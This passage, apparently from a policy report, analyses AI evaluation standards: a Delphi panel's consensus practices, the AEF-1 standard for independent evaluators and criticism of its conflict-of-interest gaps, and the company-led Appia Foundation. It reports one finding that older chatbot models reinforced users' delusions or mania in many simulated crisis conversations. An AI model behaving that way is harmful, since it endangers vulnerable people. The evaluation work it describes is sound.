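Two reviewers classified each extracted item, and they agreed closely. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.865 and 0.895 for the main categories. These values may somewhat overstate how well the reviewers would have agreed independently, because the codebook's instructions are to flag codings that seem incorrect, "not if more than one possible coding seems reasonable". If the second reviewer could see the first one's choices, some of the agreement may have been deference.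 Any such bias would affect how the project grouped the recommendations more than how the panel later rated them.

### What the panel agreed on

The panel reached consensus on 84% of the practices but only 67% of the sub-items (73 of 109). People probably find it easier to agree on a heading than on what it requires. For example, one practice is for evaluators to explain clearly who the stakeholders are and what roles they play, which hardly anyone would oppose. But a participant could easily accept that and still object to one of its sub-items, a "positionality statement" in which the designers describe the social environment and political commitments that may have influenced their choices.

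The 36 sub-items without consensus therefore matter to anyone using the result. Two evaluators could both perform and report statistical analyses, while only one calculates in advance how many runs are needed to detect a difference between two models. If the panel did not agree on that detail, both can say they meet the standard.

Of the five practices that fell short, the project described one as trending towards inclusion, three as contested and one as having no consensus. All five concern work done before the evaluation is run, so the panel accepted 15 of the 20 practices in the first two stages and all 12 in the other three. If the five were spread at random among the 32 practices, all of them would fall in the first two stages about 8% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive but could be due to chance.

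A plausible reason is that most of the later practices involve documenting or explaining something evaluators have already done, which takes fairly little effort. Several also allow exceptions. Evaluators should provide a package that lets others replicate the work "or explain reproducibility constraints", and should document rules for future versions "if any exist". Piloting a test, by contrast, takes time and money before there are any results, and the list includes no alternative to it.

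Reuel and colleagues made a similar distinction when they built a public tool for displaying evaluation results. They left out commitments made before the run, pilot runs and other decisions that rarely appear in published documents, because they feared that forms asking for this information would discourage evaluators. Their tool and the panel's list came from the same review and involve some of the same people, so this is not independent confirmation, but it suggests that the practices with the least support are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

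### The practices that split the groups

The four groups disagreed about piloting and about externally verifiable readiness checks. No breakdown of the scores by group seems to be public, so the reasons below are guesses based on what each group stands to gain or lose.

A pilot is a small trial of the test before anyone relies on it. It can reveal that a question is ambiguous, that the scoring software rejects correct answers, or that every model scores zero. The same practice also includes calibrating baselines, so that readers have something to compare a score with. A company that repeats its tests on every new model can get many uses out of each pilot. An outside evaluator with two weeks of access before a launch may have to choose between a pilot and a larger main test. Government institutes could be in either position, since they have the resources for pilots but also work to companies'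 release dates.

Readiness checks are more contentious because they involve outsiders. The practice has three main parts:

- Evaluators publicly register their hypotheses, methods and decision rules, or commit to them in some other way, before the run.
- They verify that the questions, the scoring code and the metrics are ready.
- They record how well they expect the model to do.

Requiring evaluators to publish their plan before testing is meant to stop them from fitting the plan to the result. Suppose a company tests a model for hacking ability in five ways and finds a worrying score in one. It could report only the other four, and readers would see that one was missing only if the company had already published its plan. Auditors might welcome such a rule because it protects them from clients who want to drop an awkward test. Companies might object that a public plan reveals unreleased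 products or delays a launch, and a government institute that tests for weapons risks may be unable to publish its methods at all.

Some of the disagreement may come from the wording. A participant who thinks everyone should check their scoring code but nobody should have to publish a plan has no obvious way to rate the practice as a whole. The sub-items help if readers look at them separately.

Specialists who choose their own co-authors can make stronger recommendations than a mixed panel. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. According to the newsletter that announced the Consensus project, the protocol emphasises preregistering before most of the evaluation begins. Its ten authors include people from the Alan Turing Institute, the European Commission's AI Office and several universities, but none lists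 an AI company as an affiliation. They did not have to win over anyone who disliked the idea, so their protocol provides less evidence that such people would accept it.

It is hard to say whether a third round would have settled the disputes. In Duke AI Health's *2024 Delphi Study during the Duke Summit on AI for Health Innovation*, engineers and health specialists answered three questions about AI in medicine. The two professions favoured different answers in the first two rounds, then largely converged in the third. In *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), experts lacked consensus on 19 of 48 items after the second round, and a third round with concrete examples settled only two of them. Between those rounds, 87.8% of individual ratings stayed the same. Duke's participants chose among several options, where it is fairly natural to give up a favourite and back the front-runner.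 The Consensus panel rated practices one by one, which is closer to the education study, so another round might not have changed much.

### Broad support and strong support

Under the thresholds the project announced, support for a practice is broad if every group scores at least 50%, and strong if at least two groups score above 70%. The table applies these thresholds to four invented practices, treating each score as the share of a group that supports the practice.

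| Practice | Academics and civil society | Companies | Auditors | Government | Average | Broad? | Strong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 60% | 52% | 51% | 54.5% | Yes | No |
| B | 90% | 85% | 40% | 30% | 61.3% | No | Yes |
| C | 80% | 75% | 55% | 50% | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| D | 75% | 65% | 65% | 45% | 62.5% | No | No |

Practice B has a higher average than A, yet most auditors and most government participants do not support it. Practice D has a higher average than both but meets neither threshold. A headcount would hide these differences. If the first two groups had 40 members each and the other two had 20 each, practice B would get 84 of 120 votes, or 70%.

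Broad support and strong support are useful for different things. Practice A is the better choice for a convener who wants every group to sign, because at least half of each group supports it, but the convener may struggle to find anyone who will campaign for it. Practice B has many likely first endorsers, but two groups may refuse to follow them. It could still succeed as a voluntary standard for companies, but not as one that auditors are supposed to apply.

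The 50% rule also makes the result sensitive to a few people. With 121 participants in four groups, the average group has about 30 members. If 55% of the wider field in each group supported a practice and the project drew 30 people at random from each, any one group would fall below 50% about 23% of the time. All four would reach 50% only about 35% of the time, so a practice with majority support in every group would usually miss the threshold. The real panel was not a random sample, and its groups may have been very unequal in size, which makes a near miss even harder to interpret. A practice labeled "contested" may have divided the field, or it may have fallen one vote short in the smallest group.

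The thresholds protect only the groups that the organisers chose to define. Academics and civil society share a group, although their interests differ. If that group had 34 academics and six people from civil society, 20 academics could meet the 50% threshold for a practice even if all six people from civil society opposed it. A charity that represents people harmed by AI systems therefore cannot infer from "broad support" that organisations like it agreed.

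Checking the result against the protocol requires the exact counting rules, because small details can reverse an outcome. If ten people in a group support a practice, six oppose it and five answer "don't know", support is 62.5% if the organisers exclude the "don't know" answers and 47.6% if they include them. The protocol also has to establish how the two thresholds combine to produce the verdicts of "consensus", "trending" and "contested". A full check would also need the ratings by group and a log of any departures from the plan.

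Other panels have used different rules. *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026) treated a question as settled once 80% of the panel agreed, and then dropped it from the questionnaire. All four invented practices would fall well short of that threshold. *Governing rapid technological change* sorted its results into high, medium and low consensus, while the education study looked at how tightly the ratings clustered. "The experts reached consensus" can therefore mean anything from a bare majority in each group to near unanimity, so the 27 practices are not comparable with a list of 27 from another study.

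### What taking part proves

The participants did not speak for their employers. If 80% of the company group supported a practice, that would show what some people who work in the industry think, but it would not commit any company to the practice. It also would not show that the largest AI developers were sympathetic, because "AI companies and industry" can include consultants, small start-ups and firms that only buy AI systems.

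Staff at Anthropic declined to take part, citing lack of time. There is no reason to doubt this explanation or to infer that they opposed the project. Rating all 32 practices and 109 sub-items in both rounds meant giving 282 ratings, which would take more than an hour and a half at 20 seconds each. But without them, the panel lacked their knowledge of what evaluators at a leading developer can realistically do. If the busiest people stay away, the panel will underestimate how much work its recommendations require.

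The people who took part may also have been unusually keen. The newsletter encouraged readers to propose themselves through the project's website. An open invitation helps legitimacy because it lets in people the organisers had never heard of, but someone who volunteers to rate evaluation practices probably already thinks they need improving. Inviting people by name does not remove the problem. When Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed experts in 2023 about what leading AI companies should do, they invited 92 people from companies, academia and civil society; 51 replied, and the other 41 may have been busy, indifferent or hostile.

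The Consensus panel was nevertheless large and mixed compared with several others. The European policy study had 29 experts, and the surgical panel began with 60, of whom 12% came from industry. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about which risks matter most and who is responsible for them, but its results do not give evaluators practical guidance. A larger panel reduces the influence of any one person, but it does not correct for the absence of the kinds of people who never join.

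### From ratings to endorsements

A panel can approve every practice on a list that most of its members would want to change before signing, because they rate each practice separately, whereas endorsing a standard means supporting the whole text. The longer the list, the more this matters. If each of the 27 accepted practices had 90% support, and people's opinions on one practice were unrelated to their opinions on the others, only about 6% of participants, or seven out of 121, would support all 27. The true share would be higher because real opinions are related. For example, someone who values transparency will tend to approve of many reporting practices.

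A rating also doesn't show who should do the work. An academic may agree that evaluators ought to publish a replication package without intending to prepare one. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with 50 statements but didn't have to choose between measures. The same is true of most Delphi studies. A company that endorses a standard has to consider the combined burden of all its measures, usually with legal advice.

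Anonymity encourages honest ratings, but it also prevents the convener from presenting any participant as a supporter without asking them first. In Granovetter's model, people respond to the support they can see. A summary showing that most auditors favoured a practice may reassure an audit firm slightly, but it does not identify a competitor that has already signed.

No public record seems to show who saw the AI Evaluation Consensus study's results before publication, whom the project asked to endorse them, in what order it asked, or who has endorsed them since. Without that information, it is impossible to tell whether the mixed panel made it easier to recruit endorsers later. A list of endorsers could settle this only if it separated participants from newcomers. A participant may sign to support a process they spent hours on, while an organisation that had no part in the study can judge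 the results only by the text and the names attached to it.

Participants are still the obvious people to ask for endorsements first, because they know the material and some will have lost an argument about which practices to include. If an auditor wanted mandatory readiness checks, failed to get them and endorsed the remaining practices anyway, that endorsement would be more persuasive than an enthusiast's, as Caillaud and Tirole's model implies. The auditor would have to waive anonymity and explain the disagreement in public, which not everyone would want to do.

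### A floor instead of best practice

The project presents its list as the minimum an evaluation should do, not as best practice, in order to attract wide support. Ambitious evaluators can sign and still do more, and the list has no exotic requirements to put off cautious ones. Experts at a meeting convened by the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, liked a similar idea, which they called "minimum viable evaluations". They argued that many governments and development organisations cannot afford the most advanced methods, and that a basic standard would let funders and public buyers say what they expect of an AI product.

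The development experts wanted to base the minimum standard on what an organisation with little money can manage, with a separate minimum for each level of evaluation. The Consensus project instead started from the research literature and kept the practices that a panel of specialists would accept. Its minimum standard has 27 practices, which may be a lot for a small charity that wants to test a chatbot.

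It would be a lot to ask of most of the industry as well. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt or the settings used to generate answers. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the developers' reports supplied none of these details and the outside parties' reports supplied 16.6%. For the typical benchmark, the public documentation covered 10.7% of the information the researchers looked for. The researchers checked published information against their own list of fields, not against the 27 practices, and some evaluators surely keep better records than they publish. Even so, if a standard required this information, nearly everyone would fall short of it on the day it came out.

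Calling a standard a "floor" makes it less demanding but makes ignoring it more serious, which weakens the argument that a floor is easy to endorse. A company can praise best practice without following it, since falling short of an ideal is normal, but falling short of a minimum looks like negligence, and a customer or a court may treat it that way. Whether the lower demands outweigh this risk probably depends on the endorser. An evaluator who already meets most of the requirements has little to lose, while a company that meets a tenth of them might sensibly ask for a transition period first.

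A minimum standard set by consensus also tends to leave out the practices that constrain people most. Good reporting rules require evaluators to describe a test fully, but they do little about tests that evaluators never mention. Publishing a test plan in advance would expose such omissions, but the panel split over this practice. The project could keep such practices in an optional second tier, so that evaluators who preregister get some credit and the rest can still sign the basic list. But companies may treat the basic list as all that anyone expects of them.

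Framing the practices as minimum standards may also have influenced the ratings. Someone who considers a pilot run excellent practice might still vote against making it a minimum, in which case the five rejected practices would have done better if labelled best practice. The project could test this by asking half of a future panel whether each practice should be the minimum and the other half whether it is best practice, then inviting both halves to sign the list they produced.

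## AEF-1, a standard written and first used by evaluators

The AI Evaluation Consensus questioned four groups together, whereas the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, started with evaluators alone. Its members wrote AEF-1, a standard for their own work, and began using it before seeking support from academics, civil society and others. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the network.

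The Forum introduced itself at a public event in San Diego, where it released *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, known as AEF-1. Transluce dates the standard to 4 December 2025. Transluce's invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists eight speakers, including Transluce's chief executive and chief scientist, and staff from METR, RAND, SecureBio (a non-profit concerned with biological risks) and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Another speaker was Conrad Stosz, who once ran the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and later became Transluce's head of governance. None of the eight represented an AI company or a civil society group.

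### What AEF-1 asks evaluators to show

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and deals with independence, access and transparency. It sets conditions for the relationship between an evaluator and the "system provider", usually the company that built the AI system. It doesn't cover how to design a test.

The independence conditions describe a particular evaluation, so an organisation can meet them in one project and fail in the next. Three of them matter most for the later dispute:

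- Section 2.2 says that the system provider must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. It comes with specific questions, for example about shareholdings and about staff who also work for the provider or its direct competitors.

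AEF-1 prohibits control by the provider but allows conflicts of interest if the evaluator discloses them. An evaluator could therefore satisfy section 2.4 while a team member held shares in the company under test, although the evaluator's own policy under section 2.3 might forbid this.

The checklist at the back turns the conditions into questions for the evaluator to answer, so readers can find the answers in one place. Before AEF-1, *Audit Cards* (2025) surveyed 25 earlier works and proposed a reporting checklist covering the auditor's identity, the scope and methods of the evaluation, the resources available, the integrity of the process and any review.

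Access affects what an evaluator can conclude. In August 2026, Transluce published an evaluation of how 77 versions of AI models respond to people in a mental health crisis. Most outside evaluators test models through the interface for software developers, but most people use a chatbot app, which may have extra safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce privileged access to study how responses differ between the two. Transluce could not make this comparison for older models because the companies had removed them from their apps. Readers who know this will be careful about assuming that the results for older models match what people experienced.

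Transparency concerns what an evaluator can tell the public, including the terms of its agreement with the company. If the company can delete findings before publication, readers need to know about this power and whether the company used it.

### The first users

Transluce's mental health evaluation is the best-documented use of AEF-1. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between the models and 157 invented users, then had automated judges score the conversations for 14 behaviours it had defined with over 30 clinical experts. It released the transcripts, an AEF-1 disclosure and a template of the agreements it had signed with the three companies. The template is especially useful because other evaluators can use it in their own negotiations.

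METR used the checklist in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The AI Evaluator Forum names SecureBio as the third early adopter, but the evidence for SecureBio's adoption is a page of principles, which is weaker evidence than a completed checklist.

All three organisations had speakers at the launch, so their support was expected and, by Caillaud and Tirole's reasoning, revealed little about the standard's quality. But a completed checklist, unlike approval alone, shows that the questions can be answered in a real project and gives outsiders answers to check. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) checked the answers and used them as evidence against the standard.

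### The letter of September 2026

The Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* on 18 September 2026. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for a time, with access to its systems and staff. The letter had more than 100 signatories when it appeared, and Transluce later counted more than 200.

Its five conditions go well beyond the points about editorial control, payment and access described earlier. Companies should:

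1. Use evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs and that have no other significant business with such companies.
2. Embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Let evaluators speak to the board without a filter and publish their findings. Companies may redact only for a limited time and only to protect a few interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
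4. Protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
5. Give them insider-level access, including to physical spaces and private conversations with staff.

The list of signatories extends far beyond the people who launched AEF-1. It includes Geoffrey Hinton; Stuart Russell; Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harm and bias in AI; and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. If all of them had endorsed AEF-1, the Forum could fairly claim support from several stakeholder groups.

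The signatories signed the letter in a personal capacity, and it mentions AEF-1 only as "one example" of a set of terms that others could standardise and enforce. The same sentence notes the standard's early adoption and adds that "far more work will be necessary". Signing the letter did not amount to endorsing AEF-1, because a signatory could agree with the letter without having read the 19-page standard, or while thinking it too weak. The letter therefore shows broad support for setting conditions for evaluators, but the number of people outside the Forum who support AEF-1 itself is unknown.

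This is a common risk in staged endorsement. A convener can attract a wider group by offering it a shorter, more agreeable text, and casual readers will then credit the support to the original. The Forum's wording is accurate, but a news story or sales pitch could easily fail to distinguish the two texts.

### What the companies have accepted

AI companies had already moved some way towards outside evaluation. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, described how its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate". By September 2026 there were calls from industry to embed outside organisations, which the letter's signatories welcomed, citing posts by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella. But a company can support embedded evaluation and still control who does it, who pays and what the evaluators may publish.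 AEF-1 and the letter try to settle those matters.

No AI company seems to have publicly accepted AEF-1. The closest thing to acceptance is the agreements that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed with Transluce, an evaluator that reports under AEF-1. But those agreements apply to one evaluation, and the AEF-1 disclosure is Transluce's own.

Anthropic has gone furthest in public. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which is close to the letter's fifth condition. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and said it was talking to others. Under its own criteria, evaluators need expertise and independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Because Anthropic wrote these criteria itself, it can change them without asking anyone. The letter's ban on other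 significant business may matter more for a global consulting firm than for a small non-profit.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

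Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" was broader than the letter would allow. Much of what it removed might qualify as intellectual property, but non-public information also includes things that are merely embarrassing. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than a report that doesn't disclose its deletions, because readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust, although they still can't judge the missing evidence for themselves.

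### The conflicts that the checklist misses

In two blog posts, published on 28 November and 3 December 2026, Bak-Coleman argued that evaluators in the Forum are less independent than they appear. The second post, which is about the text of AEF-1, describes a hypothetical founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

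The most convincing criticism is that the checklist's employment question covers only current jobs. It asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the system provider or its direct competitors. Someone who left OpenAI on Friday and began evaluating its models on Monday could truthfully answer no, as could someone with a job offer from the company. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for instance, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

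Bak-Coleman gives three examples from evaluations by the Forum's own members:

- One member of METR's team for the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
- A researcher left OpenAI for METR and was then credited in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI. The AEF-1 checklist in that report doesn't show the earlier job.
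- A co-author of Transluce's mental health report had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the official documentation of GPT-4o, one of the models in the evaluation.

AEF-1 is somewhat stricter than the checklist question suggests. Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts in general, which clearly include a pending job offer. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures section, so METR seems to have volunteered information that the narrow question didn't cover. But a checklist exists so that disclosure won't depend on the evaluator's conscience, and a reader who sees "No" beside a question about employment will probably assume there is no employment conflict.

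None of the examples shows that a conflict changed a result. In the mental health report, older models, including GPT-4o, reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with roughly 2% to 36% for the newest models. It is mildly reassuring that the report included such poor results for GPT-4o, although poor results for an old model also make its successors look good. Conflict-of-interest rules don't require proof of bias, because outsiders can rarely get it.

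The criticism about competitors also holds up. Section 2.2 bars the system provider from controlling the evaluator but doesn't mention the provider's rivals, so OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking that condition. The evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake the competitor held. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, an AI research company that OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over the company.

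The Forum's letter is stricter on this point than its standard. The table compares both with the *Independence and Transparency Policy* that Transluce wrote to meet section 2.3.

| Situation | AEF-1 | September letter | Transluce's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester works for the company under test | Disclose | Disclose and mitigate | The tester must step aside |
| A tester left that company last month | No specific question; general duty to disclose potential conflicts | Disclose and mitigate potential conflicts | The tester must report potential conflicts; Transluce decides what to do |
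| The company under test controls the evaluator | Not allowed | Not allowed | No funding that gives a funder editorial control |
| A rival AI company controls the evaluator | No express ban; disclose equity | Not allowed for frontier AI companies | No funding that gives a funder editorial control |

The Forum could therefore close the competitor gap by copying a sentence from its own letter. It could also add a question about the past four years of employment, consulting and job offers in another two lines.

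Transluce's recusal rule covers significant financial interests held through a spouse, partner or dependant, but not those held through siblings, parents or close friends. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about such ties. Some limit is reasonable, since few people know what shares their siblings own, but evaluators could at least disclose any relatives' interests they know about.

### Shared money and shared people

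The first post in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, by Bak-Coleman (2026), is about the Forum's twelve members and who funds them. Many belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The same people have also held roles at several organisations. A METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and the chief executive of Guidelight, another organisation Bak-Coleman discusses, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman makes an exception for a few organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology.

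According to Transluce's policy, unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees made up 6% of its revenue in 2025, and those from Anthropic employees made up 32%. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves, and as of November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations.

These figures are hard to interpret. An employee who gives money to an outside evaluator may well want it to be tough, and a donor with no editorial control can't order a better score. But Transluce would lose nearly a third of its income if Anthropic's employees stopped giving, and their ability to give probably depends partly on the value of Anthropic's shares, which a damning evaluation could reduce. That dependence can make an organisation cautious even if nobody applies pressure.

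The numbers may also be incomplete. Transluce defines a "developer employee" as someone who worked for an AI company when they made the donation, so a founder who left with a fortune in shares and donated the next day wouldn't count. Bak-Coleman similarly complains that AEF-1, in the second post's words, "lets its donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies". Evaluators could fix this by asking large donors whether a substantial part of their wealth is in an AI company.

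Ties between members are a separate problem. The letter asks companies to embed several evaluators so that they can correct one another, which works best if the evaluators don't share funders, advisers or beliefs. If most of them think the same few catastrophic risks matter most, they could all be honest and still neglect the same harms.

Some people involved in the Forum contacted Bak-Coleman after the first post and pointed to AEF-1. That is the only response Bak-Coleman reports, and it prompted the second post. AEF-1 requires disclosure, which partly answers the complaints about hidden ties but not the later complaints about what the standard leaves out. The second post was only two days old on 5 December, so the Forum may still be preparing a reply.

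### The case for a minimum based on disclosure

The best defence of AEF-1 starts from the fact that few people can test the most capable models, because the necessary knowledge is mostly acquired at AI companies or in the small community around them. A rule that excluded everyone with a recent job, a friend or a donor in the industry might leave evaluations to independent people who don't know what to look for. Disclosing such ties lets the experts work and lets readers decide how much to discount their conclusions.

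Disclosure also makes an evaluator easier to criticise than one that discloses nothing. Bak-Coleman could find the job talks because METR published its disclosures, and anyone can cite Transluce's 32% figure because Transluce publishes it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk that humans lose control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. Even if evaluators can't yet certify much, they can publish their evidence and the conditions they worked under.

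This argument defends disclosure against people who want bans, but most of Bak-Coleman's points about the checklist are requests for more disclosure. The *PNAS* rule requires authors to declare more and doesn't stop anyone from publishing. A standard based on disclosure depends on asking the right questions, so supporters of disclosure have the most reason to fix gaps in those questions. The rule for competitors is different because Bak-Coleman, like the Forum in its letter, wants control by a rival ruled out.

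Disclosure also helps only people who read it. The AP (2026) story on METR's November assessment reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and called METR "an independent monitoring group". That description is defensible, but people who read only the news story won't learn about the job talks or the redactions. Evaluators could partly remedy this by putting their most serious conflicts in the first paragraph of a report, as METR did with its redactions.

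### What disclosure cannot fix

Bak-Coleman's fourth criticism is that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' desire for future access. Everyone involved knows that an evaluator that upsets a company may not be allowed back. Adding a question about this to the checklist would be nearly useless, because almost every evaluator hopes to return and would give the same answer.

Several proposals try to take this power away from the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so that none becomes too comfortable with a company over repeated visits. Rotation would also make dismissal less of a threat, since every evaluator would expect to leave. But each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch, and a dozen closely connected organisations don't offer much variety.

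Another approach is to change who pays. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses separating the people who pay for evaluations from those who carry them out, and how to collect the money, divide it and select qualified organisations. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding, because companies now either test their own systems or choose who does. Such arrangements require the companies' agreement or a law, so evaluators can't create them with a checklist.

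*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) gives the more general reason. It treats independence as depending on the whole arrangement, including who controls the computing power, data, funding and access to models, and whether access lasts for several years on written terms. By this measure, even an evaluator with no conflicts would be only partly independent if it worked on a company's computers and the company could end that access whenever it chose. The letter partly addresses this through the conditions on retaliation and funding that it places on companies. Regulators may also set their own rules, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

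Good working conditions don't guarantee a useful evaluation either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published six days after the letter, makes this point in its title. An evaluator with full access could still run a test that measures the wrong thing. AEF-1 covers the conditions evaluators work under, so meeting every item on its checklist doesn't show that the test was sound. The practices in the AI Evaluation Consensus study, such as defining what a test measures, come closer to addressing this, and an evaluator could sensibly use them alongside AEF-1.

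The Center for Democracy and Technology adds the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An auditor with no conflicts of interest, full access and freedom to publish would have had the same trouble, because the law had already determined what the audits would examine. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the article, signed the Forum's letter a few days later. It is consistent to think that embedded evaluators need good terms and still doubt that evaluation will protect the people most affected by AI.

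### What the evaluators gained and lost by going first

Starting with evaluators gave AEF-1 practical credibility. The people who wrote it negotiate with AI companies for a living and know which terms matter. Within nine months of its release, two of them had used it in substantial evaluations, and one had contracts with three leading developers. A committee of all the stakeholder groups might not have agreed on definitions by then.

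It is less clear that AEF-1 has changed what companies do. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access a month after the letter, but its leaders had already called for outside evaluators, and it had been working with METR for a year. It had also signed the White House accord after the letter and before granting the access. The evaluators' campaign may have helped, but there is no way to tell how much.

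The drawback is that evaluators appear to have written rules to suit themselves. Better access, freedom to publish, protection from lawsuits and secure funding make evaluators' work more trustworthy, but evaluators also want these things for themselves. The conflict-of-interest rules are the ones that mainly constrain evaluators, and Bak-Coleman found the loopholes there. Self-interest would explain that pattern, but so would drafting by AI specialists who knew a great deal about access to models and little about conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman notes that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI and that about a third are to work from the Forum's own circle. A medical journal editor would probably have asked about past employment on a first reading.

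Everyone at the San Diego launch was on roughly the same side, and the criticism came almost exactly a year later. The delay did limited damage because no company had formally accepted the standard, so the Forum can revise it without renegotiating an agreement.

Lerner and Tirole's model suggests that the Forum should now try to win over a tough critic. A longer look-back period, a ban on control by competitors and a question about donors' shares would be small concessions, since METR has already disclosed more than the employment question requires and the letter already rejects ownership by any frontier company. If Bak-Coleman or a similar critic then endorsed the revised text, the standard's reputation would gain more than it would from the endorsement of another dozen evaluators.

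## The Appia Foundation, a standards body started by companies

The Appia Foundation involved AI companies from the start, unlike AEF-1, which evaluators wrote without them and which no AI company seems to have accepted. The Linux Foundation (2026), an American non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced Appia on 17 June 2026 with 13 founding members, all businesses.

Appia plans to publish specifications, which are lists of criteria precise enough for an assessor to check. Existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, describe in general terms what companies should do, but buyers have no agreed way to find out whether a particular system meets them. Appia's specifications will state each requirement in one layer and explain how to assess it in another. A system that meets the criteria "conforms" to the specification. The Appia Foundation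 warns that conformity is a technical result and doesn't mean a company has complied with the law.

### The thirteen founders

The table groups members as Appia does. The last column combines what they said at the launch with what they probably hope to gain.

| Role | Founding members | Interest in the specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI in their products and services | Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens | Checking what suppliers sell them; showing customers that their own systems meet the rules |
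| Suppliers of models, platforms and computing | Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Satisfying many customers with one set of evidence |
| Organisations that test, assess and certify | Naaia, Nemko | More demand for their services, and clearer criteria to work from |
| Insurers | Armilla AI | Evidence for pricing AI risks |

The AI Evaluation Consensus study would have put all 13 of Appia's founding members into two of its four groups, industry and auditors. None of them comes from government, academia or civil society. At the launch, Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, said that people deserve to know that someone has properly assessed the AI systems that make decisions about their loans, schools and jobs, but none of the founders represents those people.

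The founders want different things. Siemens and Mastercard buy AI models, so they have reason to want strict criteria for OpenAI and Google, and lenient ones for whatever they add themselves. OpenAI and Google would presumably prefer the reverse. Negotiation between the two sides could produce reasonably demanding rules for both. It does less to protect people outside the supply chain, such as a rejected job applicant, because neither side pays for harm to them unless a court or regulator requires it.

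The assessors also have a commercial interest in the specifications. Nemko Digital (2026), the AI arm of the product-testing company Nemko, expects them to strengthen every part of its business, including its work preparing clients for audits.

### Who writes and who votes

Appia's members write the specifications in working groups that any member can join. Membership has three levels: steering, general and contributor. Appia doesn't seem to have published its charter or its fees, so the best guide to who votes is how similar projects work.

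Appia belongs to the Joint Development Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that gives new standards projects a ready-made legal structure. In these projects, working groups draft a specification and a steering committee approves the final version, as described in LF Decentralized Trust's *Introduction to Standards for OSS Projects*. One example is the UXL Foundation, which writes a specification for chip software under the same host and, according to its *Membership* page, has the same three membership levels. Apart from Linux Foundation dues, UXL charges steering members $20,000 a year, general members $5,000 and contributors nothing. Contributors can attend meetings and propose text but have no part in the working groups' decisions. Only steering members can be elected to the committee that ratifies the specification.

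If Appia has copied these rules, a university could join as a contributor and draft a clause, but other members would decide whether to keep it. Appia invites newcomers to join as general or contributing members, but the invitation doesn't mention the steering level, which suggests that founders may already hold the most powerful seats.

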